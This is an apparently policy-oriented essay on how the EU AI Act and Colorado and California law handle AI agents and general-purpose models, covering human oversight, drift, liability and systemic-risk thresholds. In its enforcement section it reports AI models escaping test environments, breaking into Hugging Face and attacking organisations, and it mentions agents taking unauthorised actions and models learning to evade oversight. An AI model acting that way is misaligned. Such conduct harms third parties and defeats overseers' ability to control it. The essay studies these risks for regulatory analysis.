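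They give too little weight to a qualification in the article. Nannini and colleagues emphasise that the measures apply only as far as they are "appropriate and proportionate", and that the risk assessment determines what that means. Officials could review the agent's record searches afterwards, but if an action is irreversible and the remaining risk is unacceptable, a person must be able to intervene before it happens. The provider could therefore comply by making the agent wait for approval before it sends any refusal, so the stop button would not have to undo anything. According to Nannini and colleagues, the act requires such intervention regardless of the risk assessment only for biometric identification. Its strictest oversight rule thus concerns technology such as face matching, which supports the second premise.

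*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) accepts that oversight has limits when it only reacts to what an agent does, but notes that Article 14 still requires effective oversight. Providers would therefore have to build in oversight that works in advance, as one layer among several.

If officials spend five minutes on each of the 1,700 refusals, approval will take about 142 hours, or three and a half weeks of one person's work. Officials would also have to make these decisions if the office used the scoring program instead, so the agent still saves them the work of collecting records and writing letters. But the office will be tempted to cut each review to one minute. Nannini and colleagues cite the legal scholar Fink, who warns that the human overseer may become a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented.

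*A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) proposes concentrating oversight on the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates several agents. This software divides a task, assigns the parts, checks results and can pause for human approval when a step is risky or uncertain. The paper distinguishes a human "in the loop", who takes part in each decision, from one "on the loop", who supervises the operation as a whole. For example, a housing office could put an official in the loop for refusals and on the loop for record searches.

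They also distinguish the model's choice of the next action, which is partly random, from the commands that carry it out, which usually work like ordinary software. A tester can therefore check that the system blocks every refusal an official hasn't approved, whatever the model writes. To that extent, contrary to the fourth premise, an agent can have fixed, measurable behaviour. This holds only if the block is ordinary code. Hacker and Holweg note that developers often use language models for orchestration as well, and a model that decides when to ask for approval might decide wrongly. Nannini and colleagues add that a model may even have learned in training to evade oversight.

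For contracts, Hacker and Holweg propose a "traffic light" system, in which the authorisation an agent needs depends on the risk of the task. They also propose a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent. The housing office could adopt similar rules that let the agent search records freely and request missing papers under supervision, but never refuse aid on its own.

### What the housing office has to do

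The city is the deployer, and its main duties are in Article 26. It must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people with authority in charge of oversight, monitor the system, keep the system's logs and suspend its use if a serious risk appears. As a public body, the city must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before it starts using the system.

The logging duty works well for agents and may be more useful for them than for the scoring program. If an applicant complains, a full log could show which records the agent opened and which letter it sent, whereas the program's log would contain little more than the inputs and a score.

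Other duties need adapting. Where the city controls the input data, it must ensure they are representative enough for the system's purpose. Officials choose the scoring program's inputs and can inspect them beforehand, but the agent collects many of its own inputs while it works. The city must also assess the effects on fundamental rights, mainly at the start of deployment, and update the assessment when circumstances change. If the agent's behaviour shifts gradually, officials may not know when an update is due.

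Gardhouse and colleagues find it troubling that deployers have comparatively light duties, since the deployer may have the most control over an agent. A housing office that deploys an agent, for example, decides which databases it can open and which letters it can send. Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the provider has to specify oversight measures but the deployer does not have to implement them.

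That reading is open to dispute, because Article 26 requires the deployer to take technical and organisational measures to follow the instructions. If the instructions require an official to approve every refusal, an office that switches off the approval step would seem to break the law. Gardhouse and colleagues have a stronger case if the instructions only recommend "suitable supervision". The strength of the city's duty would then depend on how precisely a software company had written the instructions.

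Nugteren identifies an earlier gap. When the city buys the agent, it has no standard way to specify how the agent should work with the city's existing automated systems, what it should log or where it should stop. Officials also cannot easily verify these properties afterwards.

### Agents that change after approval

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that the system meets the requirements. A later "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The act defines this as a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. When the supplier of the scoring program retrains it on new cases, the change is easy to see.

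Nannini and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change in an agent:

- Foreseen adaptation, such as choosing from a documented set of tools or retrieving documents, is not a substantial modification if the provider tested for it.
- Continued learning may be one. If the housing agent's weights change in response to officials' corrections, it becomes a different system from the one that the provider assessed.
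- Drift is the hardest case. The agent might store notes on past cases and gradually become more suspicious of applicants from one district, although nobody has changed its software.

They conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot comply with the act. They call this the current legal position, but the duties do not apply yet. If they are right about the requirements, the act will keep such agents off the market rather than overlook them. That is different from the failing in the fifth premise and may not be a failing at all.

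Providers can make drift easier to trace. Nannini and colleagues recommend saving versions of the agent's tools, memory and rules at set intervals, comparing its behaviour with a baseline and starting a reassessment when the difference passes a threshold. For example, if the housing agent asked 12% of applicants for extra papers during testing, the provider might investigate when the figure reaches 18%. The provider could not tell from the comparison alone whether the agent or the applicants had changed, but the saved versions would help it find out. The provider could also erase the agent's memory after each case, but the agent would then lose any useful experience it had gained.

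### When a customer becomes the provider

The scoring program may involve only two parties, a developer and a city that agreed on its purpose from the start. The agent involves at least three. The model provider trains the language model, the system provider turns it into a housing agent, and the city deploys it. Most duties for high-risk systems fall on the system provider, which depends on the model provider for information. The model provider has separate duties, including giving companies that build on its model a "good understanding" of what the model can and cannot do. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this duty too vague, because the model provider could satisfy it with general warnings, and the system provider has few ways to demand more. The model provider also cannot foresee every risk that a particular set of tools will create.

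A customer that gives a system a high-risk purpose can become its provider under Article 25, like the employer who broke the supplier's terms by using an office assistant to rank applicants. The same applies to a company or authority that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it. Suppose the city had bought an office assistant instead of a housing agent, and officials had connected it to the housing register even though the supplier had clearly excluded decisions on public benefits. As provider, the city would have to manage the risks, measure the accuracy and design the oversight itself.

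The Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 regulation that postponed the high-risk duties, amended Article 25(2) to require the original provider to help in such cases. The provider must supply technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access, including for testing. These duties do not apply if the provider has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system into a high-risk one.

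The supplier in the example had made such an exclusion. It keeps the assistant out of the high-risk category and releases the supplier from the duty to help. The city then has all the obligations of a provider but no right under Article 25(2) to the information it needs. One can defend this as a penalty on the city for ignoring a clear warning. But the exception gives suppliers another reason to exclude as many high-risk uses as possible.

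*Mind The Gap* (2026) overstates the problem when it argues that the separation between provider and deployer "collapses" in agents with many components, because Article 25 does identify a responsible party in the city's case. However, that party may lack the means to comply. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the makers of the tools an agent uses, such as a payment service or a search engine, are often neither model providers nor system providers, so the act relies mainly on contracts to make them share information.

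### Blame for an adapted model

Deciding who must comply is different from deciding who caused a particular harm. Wang and colleagues use an American product liability rule, the component parts doctrine, to explain the second problem. A company that supplies a part for a larger product is liable only if the part itself is defective, if building it into the product makes it defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in that work. A court can apply this rule to a car with faulty brakes because an engineer can remove the brakes and examine them separately.

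An adapted model does not separate into parts in the same way. If the software company fine-tunes a language model on old housing cases and the agent later rejects a qualified applicant, nobody can separate the original developer's weights from the software company's. A court would have to establish what each party changed and how the change led to the harm. Wang and colleagues expect this to make lawsuits longer and more expensive.

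They extend the point to models that a company builds into a larger application without fine-tuning, but it is weaker there because the original model is unchanged. An investigator can run that model again with different instructions or tools and see whether the error disappears. This test may not isolate the cause, because the instructions and the model produce the error together, but it narrows the possibilities.

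Finding the faulty step can be difficult even with complete records. Nugteren cites a 2025 study of failures in multi-agent systems, in which the best AI method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in 14.2%. Human experts spent more than 30 hours labelling the failures and were uncertain about 15% to 30% of them. Newer models may do better, but investigators of a real incident may not have complete records. Model providers report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, while providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities, so each may receive only part of the account.

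A rejected applicant may not need to wait for that investigation. Wang and colleagues note that product liability law can hold everyone in the supply chain liable to the injured person and let them divide the cost later. Data protection law also makes clear whom the applicant can pursue, which in this example is the city. According to Nannini and colleagues, Spain's data protection authority advised in February 2026 that an organisation that deploys an agent and determines its purposes remains responsible for how the agent processes personal data, however autonomously it works.

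## General-purpose models and systemic risk in the EU Act

The AI Act classes a housing agent as high-risk because its purpose appears on a list. Chapter V instead places duties on the companies that develop general-purpose models, whatever customers do with those models. The heaviest of these duties concern dangers such as large cyberattacks. If Chapter V covers what the high-risk rules leave out, the argument that EU law fits agents poorly is much weaker.

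### From exemption to a separate chapter

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules specifically for general-purpose AI. Legislators then tried several ways of adding some:

| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Council presidency's draft | Outside the law until somebody gives it a purpose that the law covers |
| December 2022 | Council's position | High-risk duties, in a form the Commission would settle later |
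| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Duties for every "foundation model", whatever its size |
| December 2023 | Political agreement | Light duties for all general-purpose models, heavier ones for the most advanced |

The 2021 draft placed all the obligations for high-risk uses on the customer, since a company that put a general-purpose system to a high-risk use would become its provider. The Council's 2022 text placed them on the original provider instead, but exempted any provider whose instructions excluded all high-risk uses. A supplier of office assistants can still use much the same exemption today.

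The Council's negotiators had been working on the general-purpose articles for months when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the Council adopted its position six days after the release, on 6 December 2022. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, give more weight to the chatbot, writing that policymakers noticed a significant gap in the law after its release and added provisions late in the process. ChatGPT's influence is easier to see in Parliament's text, which required developers to reduce foreseeable risks, register their models and summarise the copyrighted material in their training data. The same text dropped "content" from the general definition of an AI system, although the 2021 proposal had included it.

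Boine and Rolnick, a legal researcher and a computer scientist, make a better point about the years before the proposal. In a white paper of February 2020, the Commission planned to judge risk by sector and intended use. That June, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with no intended purpose. The Commission still based its April 2021 proposal on the white paper's approach. Boine and Rolnick call this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices constrained later ones.

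Boine and Rolnick also trace a change in what officials meant by AI. The Commission's 2018 definition described systems that analyse their environment and act with some autonomy to achieve goals, which sounds like a description of an agent. The 2021 definition was a list of techniques, including ordinary statistics. They attribute the change partly to two scandals, over the COMPAS reoffending scores in 2016 and over Cambridge Analytica, a firm that used Facebook data to target voters, in 2018. Neither COMPAS's maker nor Cambridge Analytica called its software AI, but journalists and politicians did. This partly supports the premise that drafters had narrow systems in mind. However, both scandals broke before the Commission published its 2018 definition, and the examples attached to that definition already included face recognition and search engines, so the officials' idea of AI may have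 changed less than their wording.

Boine and Rolnick compare adding general-purpose rules to a law about end uses to fitting "a square peg into a round hole". The comparison suits the Council's text, which extended the high-risk duties to systems without an intended purpose. It suits the final act less well, because the negotiators gave general-purpose models their own definitions, duties and enforcer, in a chapter that covers models regardless of their intended purpose. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy had argued for codes of conduct instead of binding duties on models. The agreement kept the duties binding but left most of the detail to a code of practice.

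### What counts as general-purpose and as systemic

Article 3 of the act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other systems. The definition mentions self-supervised training only as an example, whereas Wang and colleagues treat it as the main distinguishing feature. "Significant generality" is hard to measure, so in July 2025 the Commission published a rule of thumb. A model normally qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 operations (single additions or multiplications) and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video.

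The Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open models are exempt from some of these requirements unless their models pose systemic risk.

The act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because it could foreseeably harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale along the chain of companies that use the model. An agent that wrongly refuses one family a rent subsidy does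 serious harm, but this is not a systemic risk under the act's definition.

A provider whose model poses systemic risk must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

### A model between two thresholds

Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Engineers usually estimate the number of operations for a language model as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data.

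Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The estimated training computation is 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 2.4 × 10^25 operations. That is more than twice the EU threshold, so the model is presumed to pose systemic risk, and the company must notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the heavier duties. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also has safety duties for models trained with large amounts of computation, but its threshold is 10^26 operations. The company could use four times as much computation and still fall below it.

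The European rule may still make people in Seoul safer. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that the EU code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so making a different version for each market would cost too much. If the company trains its model to refuse requests for help with weapons, Korean users get the same refusals. But the compute rule would not give the Korean government a right to see the company's risk assessment.

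Neither number marks a point at which models become dangerous. *The European Union AI Act* (2024), an analysis by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, puts GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25 operations and Meta's Llama 2 at 8 × 10^23, so the EU threshold falls between the best model of 2023 and a good but less capable one. Bruegel also wrote that no available model reached the threshold, which its own figure for GPT-4 contradicts. Better training methods can produce equally capable models with less computation, and as chips get cheaper, more companies will reach the threshold with models that are no longer among the most advanced. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

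The threshold creates only a presumption. A provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite the computation. The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. Annex XIII lists what it should consider:

- the number of parameters, the training data and the amount of computation
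- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results in tests of capability, including how well the model adapts to new tasks, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use
- reach, which the act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use the model

Under the EU Act's provisions on general-purpose models and systemic risk, an agent's autonomy and tools can determine which rules apply, although they don't affect whether it is an AI system or whether its purpose is high-risk.

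### The risks that every provider must assess

Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. It is voluntary, though a company that refuses to sign has to demonstrate compliance in some other way. The code's safety chapter requires providers of models with systemic risk to look for whatever large-scale dangers their model may pose, and always to assess four:

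- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where a model makes it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or makes an attack more destructive.
- Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence, where a model makes large, sophisticated cyberattacks possible, for instance on a power grid.
- Harmful manipulation, where somebody uses a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or powerful decision-makers.

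The third is no longer speculative. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that models with their safeguards off had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help.

None of the four risks comes from a scoring system. A credit score can lead a bank to refuse someone a mortgage, but it cannot resist being switched off or help anyone make nerve gas. The second premise, that drafters had narrow systems in mind, is therefore false of this part of the law. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) adds threats to fundamental rights to the list, and these are closer to the concerns of the high-risk rules. Under the code, a provider must consider whether its model poses such threats, but they are not among the risks it must assess in every case.

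According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the code also requires a provider to name who within the company oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who gives independent assurance. The provider must also give those people enough money, staff, information and computing power. These rules are much more precise than the contracts linking a model provider to an agent's builder and users, but they apply only within the provider.

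### Whether the chapter cures the misfit

Wang and colleagues doubt that rules for models can work. A model's uses carry such different risks that the only properties they share are technical ones, such as the model's size and the computation behind it. Regulators like these properties because they are easy to define and measure, but they are often poor proxies for harm. Wang and colleagues conclude that rules based on them tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". They want lawmakers to regulate uses and effects, and to rely on technical proxies sparingly.

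City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, took almost the opposite view soon after Parliament approved the act in March 2024. It called special scrutiny of the most advanced models the act's "most reasonable and well-targeted provision" but attacked the high-risk list. It argued that existing discrimination law can deal with a biased hiring tool, while heavy duties make sense for a model that could design biological weapons. It also complained that developers of general-purpose models still face the high-risk rules when customers use their products for tasks such as sorting CVs.

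The two disagree partly because they are thinking of different harms. Training compute does not indicate whether a model will rank women below men, so a compute threshold would be a bad way to find discriminatory software, as Wang and colleagues say. Their remedy, regulating use, is much less convincing for weapons and cyberattacks. Such rules work when the user is an employer or a bank that can be inspected and fined, but someone who wants to make a pathogen will not comply with a requirement to file an impact assessment. Schwab and colleagues add that a model acquires dangerous capabilities during training, that every product built on it inherits them, and that examining one application cannot reveal them. Only the developer can test for them before the model spreads.

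The duties are more substantial than the computation threshold, which only determines which models they apply to. The provider has to investigate particular dangers and, under the code, it should take account of the tools a model can reach and how closely people supervise it. Wang and colleagues are right that the provider must do this without knowing most of the settings in which its model will be used. Bruegel made a similar objection in 2024, when companies were starting to connect chatbots to shopping and travel services. It argued that nobody can assess systemic risk by looking at a single model, because the model interacts with so much other software.

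The larger weakness is that some harms are covered by neither set of rules. Suppose an agent that handles a small firm's accounts pays a forged invoice and then deletes the records. Bookkeeping is not on the high-risk list, and the loss is far too small to be systemic, even if the agent's model is well above the threshold. The firm may have a claim in contract or under product liability law, but neither the high-risk duties nor the systemic-risk duties require anyone to have tested the agent for this failure. A thousand such losses might amount to a systemic risk if they had a common cause in the model, and its provider would then have to act, though someone would first have to notice the pattern.

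### Dangerous models that are not general

The chapter covers only general-purpose models, so a specialised model can be dangerous and still fall outside it. Evo 2, which predicts DNA, is a good test case. Its developers, led by the Arc Institute in California, trained the largest version, with 40 billion parameters, on about 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code. The usual formula for training compute gives 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12), or about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, which is less than a quarter of the EU threshold.

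The Commission could designate a model below the threshold, but only if the model is general-purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts Evo 2 as general-purpose, but under the Commission's rule of thumb it probably isn't, since it generates DNA and not language, images or video. The rule is only indicative, however, and Annex XIII lists "biological sequences" among the inputs and outputs, so one could argue that Evo 2 is general-purpose.

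The high-risk list would not help either, because none of its entries covers the design of genes or proteins. The act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data, a sensible precaution that the act did not require.

Smaller general models raise a milder version of the same problem. Bruegel points out that they can be as versatile as large ones and are not necessarily less risky, yet they avoid the stricter duties. The chapter may still apply indirectly to specialised models. If a large language model can operate a biological design program for someone with little training, the language model's provider has to consider that among the model's biological risks.

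### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. While the Commission lacked enforcement powers, the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026, The Next Web reported. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told the same outlet that a company can now be fined simply for refusing a request for information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation.

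The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explains that the Commission's AI Office has sole authority over the rules for general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the postponement of the high-risk duties does not affect these powers. The EU has therefore started to enforce the rules for general-purpose models sixteen months before those on CV sorting and credit scoring, although it added the chapter on models last.

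The office is small for the job. Of its 140 staff, 40 were working on AI safety in June, according to Agence Europe. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

The first cases arose before the Commission's new powers took effect. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that the models that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission first used its new powers in late August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model after release.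 It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

Officials were confident in public. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). In October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, called the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). On the same day, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting about loss of control, according to the European Commission.

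OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily. According to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. Uuk writes that it also asked about reports that new models are technically harder to monitor. His newsletter also summarises an open letter whose signatories complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computation and test results.

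Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. Fines could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. The Commission said only that it was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

Any case would be harder to bring because the act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' models escaped during tests. Some lawyers think the act therefore does not cover the incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggested treating them instead as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This approach has some support in the act's recitals, under which providers should manage systemic risk throughout a model's life. The exemption would also be weaker if a company had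 been testing a model that was already on the market.

The exemption makes sense for a face matcher, which cannot hurt anyone while its developers run it on stored photographs, but an agent with internet access can do damage on its first day of testing. Schwab and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 occasions across ten evaluation runs when agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. The act withholds the exemption from "testing in real world conditions", but it defines such testing as a trial of a system "for its intended purpose" outside the laboratory. That definition does not cover a model that breaks out of a laboratory and hacks another company.

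## Automated decisions, frontier models and chatbots in US state law

The EU deals with biased scoring programs and escaped agents in different chapters of one act. American states mostly use separate laws for frontier models, chatbots and automated decisions about people. Colorado passed the first broad state law on automated decisions. Its legislators wrote the law after the release of ChatGPT and rewrote it two years later, so it is a good test of the premise that legislators had narrow systems in mind.

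### Colorado's 2024 act

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) on 17 May 2024. Its definition of an AI system follows the revised OECD wording, so it covers scoring programs, chatbots and agents. But most of its duties applied only to "high-risk" systems, those that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in making one.

A consequential decision was one with a legal or similarly significant effect on a Colorado resident's access to, or the cost of, education, work, loans, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and could change the outcome.

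The act mainly addressed "algorithmic discrimination", which occurs when the use of an AI system leads to unlawful differences in how people are treated or affected, on grounds such as race, sex, age, disability or limited English. Developers and deployers both had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable risks of such discrimination.

Developers had to give customers a summary of the kinds of training data, a statement of the system's known limitations and an account of how they had tested it for performance and discrimination. A developer who learned that its system had probably discriminated had 90 days to tell the attorney general and its known customers. Deployers had to run a risk management programme, assess the system's impact every year and tell people about the system before it affected a decision. Anyone who received an adverse decision was entitled to the main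 reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

These duties suit a program that scores prospective tenants from 1 to 100. Its developer knows what data went into it and can check whether equally qualified applicants from different groups get similar scores. A change caused by a system's continued learning did not count as a modification if the deployer had planned for it in the first impact assessment and it was recorded in the technical documentation. That provision would work for a tenant-scoring program that retrains every month, but less well for an agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody planned.

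The law listed calculators, spreadsheets and chatbots whose use policy prohibited discriminatory or harmful content as technologies that were not high-risk. This exclusion did not apply if the technology made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. Technology that did neither would not have been high-risk anyway, so the exclusion did not change which systems the law covered, though it may have reassured suppliers. Apart from the high-risk rules, companies only had to tell people when they were talking to an AI system, unless this was obvious.

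### What legislators removed from the bill

As introduced in the Colorado General Assembly, the bill had a separate section on general-purpose models. The section's definition of these models and its duties on documentation, copyright and training data closely resembled the EU's. Other sections required developers to mark artificial images, sound and video. A Senate committee amendment still mentioned general-purpose models, but the signed act did not.

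Colorado's legislators cannot have overlooked these models, because they had a draft that regulated them and enacted only the part about decisions. This supports a weaker form of the second premise, since legislators chose to let the harms of narrow systems shape the final law.

Another amendment made the law fit general-purpose systems better. Under the introduced bill, a system was high-risk only if somebody had "specifically developed and marketed" it for consequential decisions or substantially modified it for them. The signed act instead classified a system by what it did once deployed. A general assistant that nobody sold for tenant screening would have fallen outside the first definition, but the second covered it once a landlord relied on it to choose tenants. Colorado thus avoided the EU's difficulty in deciding whether a product sold for "any task" has a high-risk purpose. However,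 the developer's duty of care covered only "intended and contracted uses", so the landlord might have been the only party responsible.

The sponsors' statements mostly concern the same harms as the text of the legislation. Manny for Colorado's press release, *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* (2024), referred to fairness and ethics in general terms. When the Senate passed the replacement bill, the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* gave examples of people who are refused a home or a job, lose their health care or see their insurance rates "mysteriously skyrocket". Scoring programs were making such decisions about individual people long before chatbots existed.

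### How the act came to be replaced

Polis had signed the 2024 act with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to Workforce Bulletin. Software companies wanted the act narrowed, and in December 2024 their trade group BSA (2024) proposed tying the high-risk category to a system's intended purpose, much as the introduced bill had done. Legislators later delayed the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

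On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the act. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists four claims: that the act compels and burdens speech, regulates business outside Colorado, is too vague, and violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side.

xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) begins by comparing AI with the printing press as a way of spreading knowledge. The comparison suits xAI's chatbot, Grok, much better than a number that tells a landlord whom to reject. According to Gibson (2026), in *xAI v. Weiser*, a summary of the case, another argument is that liability would push deployers to adjust their systems until the results were balanced between demographic groups. This objection applies to a tenant score as much as to a chatbot.

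On 27 April, the court suspended enforcement at the joint request of xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general. Senators introduced a replacement bill on 1 May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) page records that the bill passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, and that Polis signed it on 14 May. The lawsuit probably added to the pressure, but CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that legislators had been trying to revise the act since 2024. By May, the June start date was also only weeks away.

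### What the 2026 act keeps and drops

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates "automated decision-making technology" instead of AI. The term covers any technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or ranking, that somebody uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The technology need not have learned from data. A bank's regression formula therefore qualifies, although its status under the EU definition is disputed. Even a spreadsheet that automatically rejects everyone below a certain income may qualify, because the only spreadsheets the act excludes are those that require human analysis and don't use machine learning.

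The duties apply when the output "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The list of consequential decisions is similar to the old one but no longer includes access to legal services.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care against discrimination | Developers and deployers | None |
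| Risk programme and yearly impact assessment | Deployers | None |
| Developer's documents | Include tests for performance and discrimination | Intended uses, data categories, limitations, instructions |
| Notice that a system is in use | Before the decision | Before the decision |
| After an adverse decision | Main reasons, correction of data, appeal | Explanation of the system's role within 30 days, correction of data, reconsideration |
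| Human review | Where technically feasible | Where commercially reasonable |

The change is substantial because nobody now has to look for discrimination before it happens. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and the new act requires courts to divide liability between developer and deployer according to their relative fault. It also voids contract clauses that make one of them cover liability for the other's discrimination. Holland & Knight (2026) therefore advises companies to review their contracts with AI suppliers immediately.

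Some of the new duties suit general-purpose models better than the old ones did. Developers have to describe the categories of training data only "to the extent known", whereas New Mexico's failed bill would have required them to state the proportion of each ethnic group in every data set. They must tell deployers about changes to a model's parameters or default settings that are likely to affect its performance. A person who receives an adverse decision can ask which version of the system the deployer used, which is useful when a supplier updates its model several times a year.

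The 2026 act may be weaker than the 2024 act for at least one narrow system. The 2024 act would have covered a face matcher that blocked a housing application. The 2026 act excludes activities related to fraud prevention, including identity verification, and that clause has no exception for face recognition. If a letting agency's software wrongly fails to match an applicant's selfie to their passport, the agency could argue that the law does not apply. Whether that argument succeeds may depend on whether the words "required under state or federal law", at the end of the clause, limit the whole clause or only its last item.

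### Draft rules and the unfinished lawsuit

The new duties start on 1 January 2027, and by then the attorney general must adopt rules on explanations, data correction and human review. His office filed a draft on 11 August 2026. According to the law blog Byte Back (2026), the draft sets detailed standards for when a system materially influences a decision and for what counts as meaningful human review.

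The draft also extends duties to "midstream developers", presumably companies that adapt someone else's technology before a deployer uses it. This could matter a lot for products built on language models. Under the act, the maker of a component generally counts as a developer only if it designed, marketed or configured the component for such decisions. A company that turns a general model into a tenant-screening product would therefore owe the duties, but the model's original developer often would not.

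The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, submitted comments in July on ambiguities in the law and on how it should fit with existing privacy rules. The Colorado attorney general's office planned to circulate a revised draft by 23 September, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set the public hearing for 26 October.

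The lawsuit could still delay the law. HR Dive (2026) reported that xAI would seek an injunction or amend its complaint within 28 days of Colorado adopting new rules or legislation. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) explains that companies are protected from penalties for alleged violations until 14 days after the court decides on an injunction. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that on 8 October the case was continuing and enforcement was suspended.

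The suspension was written for the 2024 act, so its effect on the replacement is uncertain. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) also describes the case as a possible cause of delay. xAI's objection about balancing results between groups is probably weaker now because the new act does not impose a duty of care against discrimination. The company could still object to the required notices and explanations.

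### California and New York on frontier models

In the year that Colorado passed its first act, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which dealt with critical harms from large models and not with fair access to jobs or housing. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down completely, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage.

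Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it applied to the largest and most expensive models without considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous.

Newsom's warning about small models is well founded. Evo 2, the model that generates DNA, was trained with about a fortieth of the computation needed to reach the bill's threshold. His other objection is less convincing, because rules on use, such as Colorado's, do little to stop someone from building a weapon.

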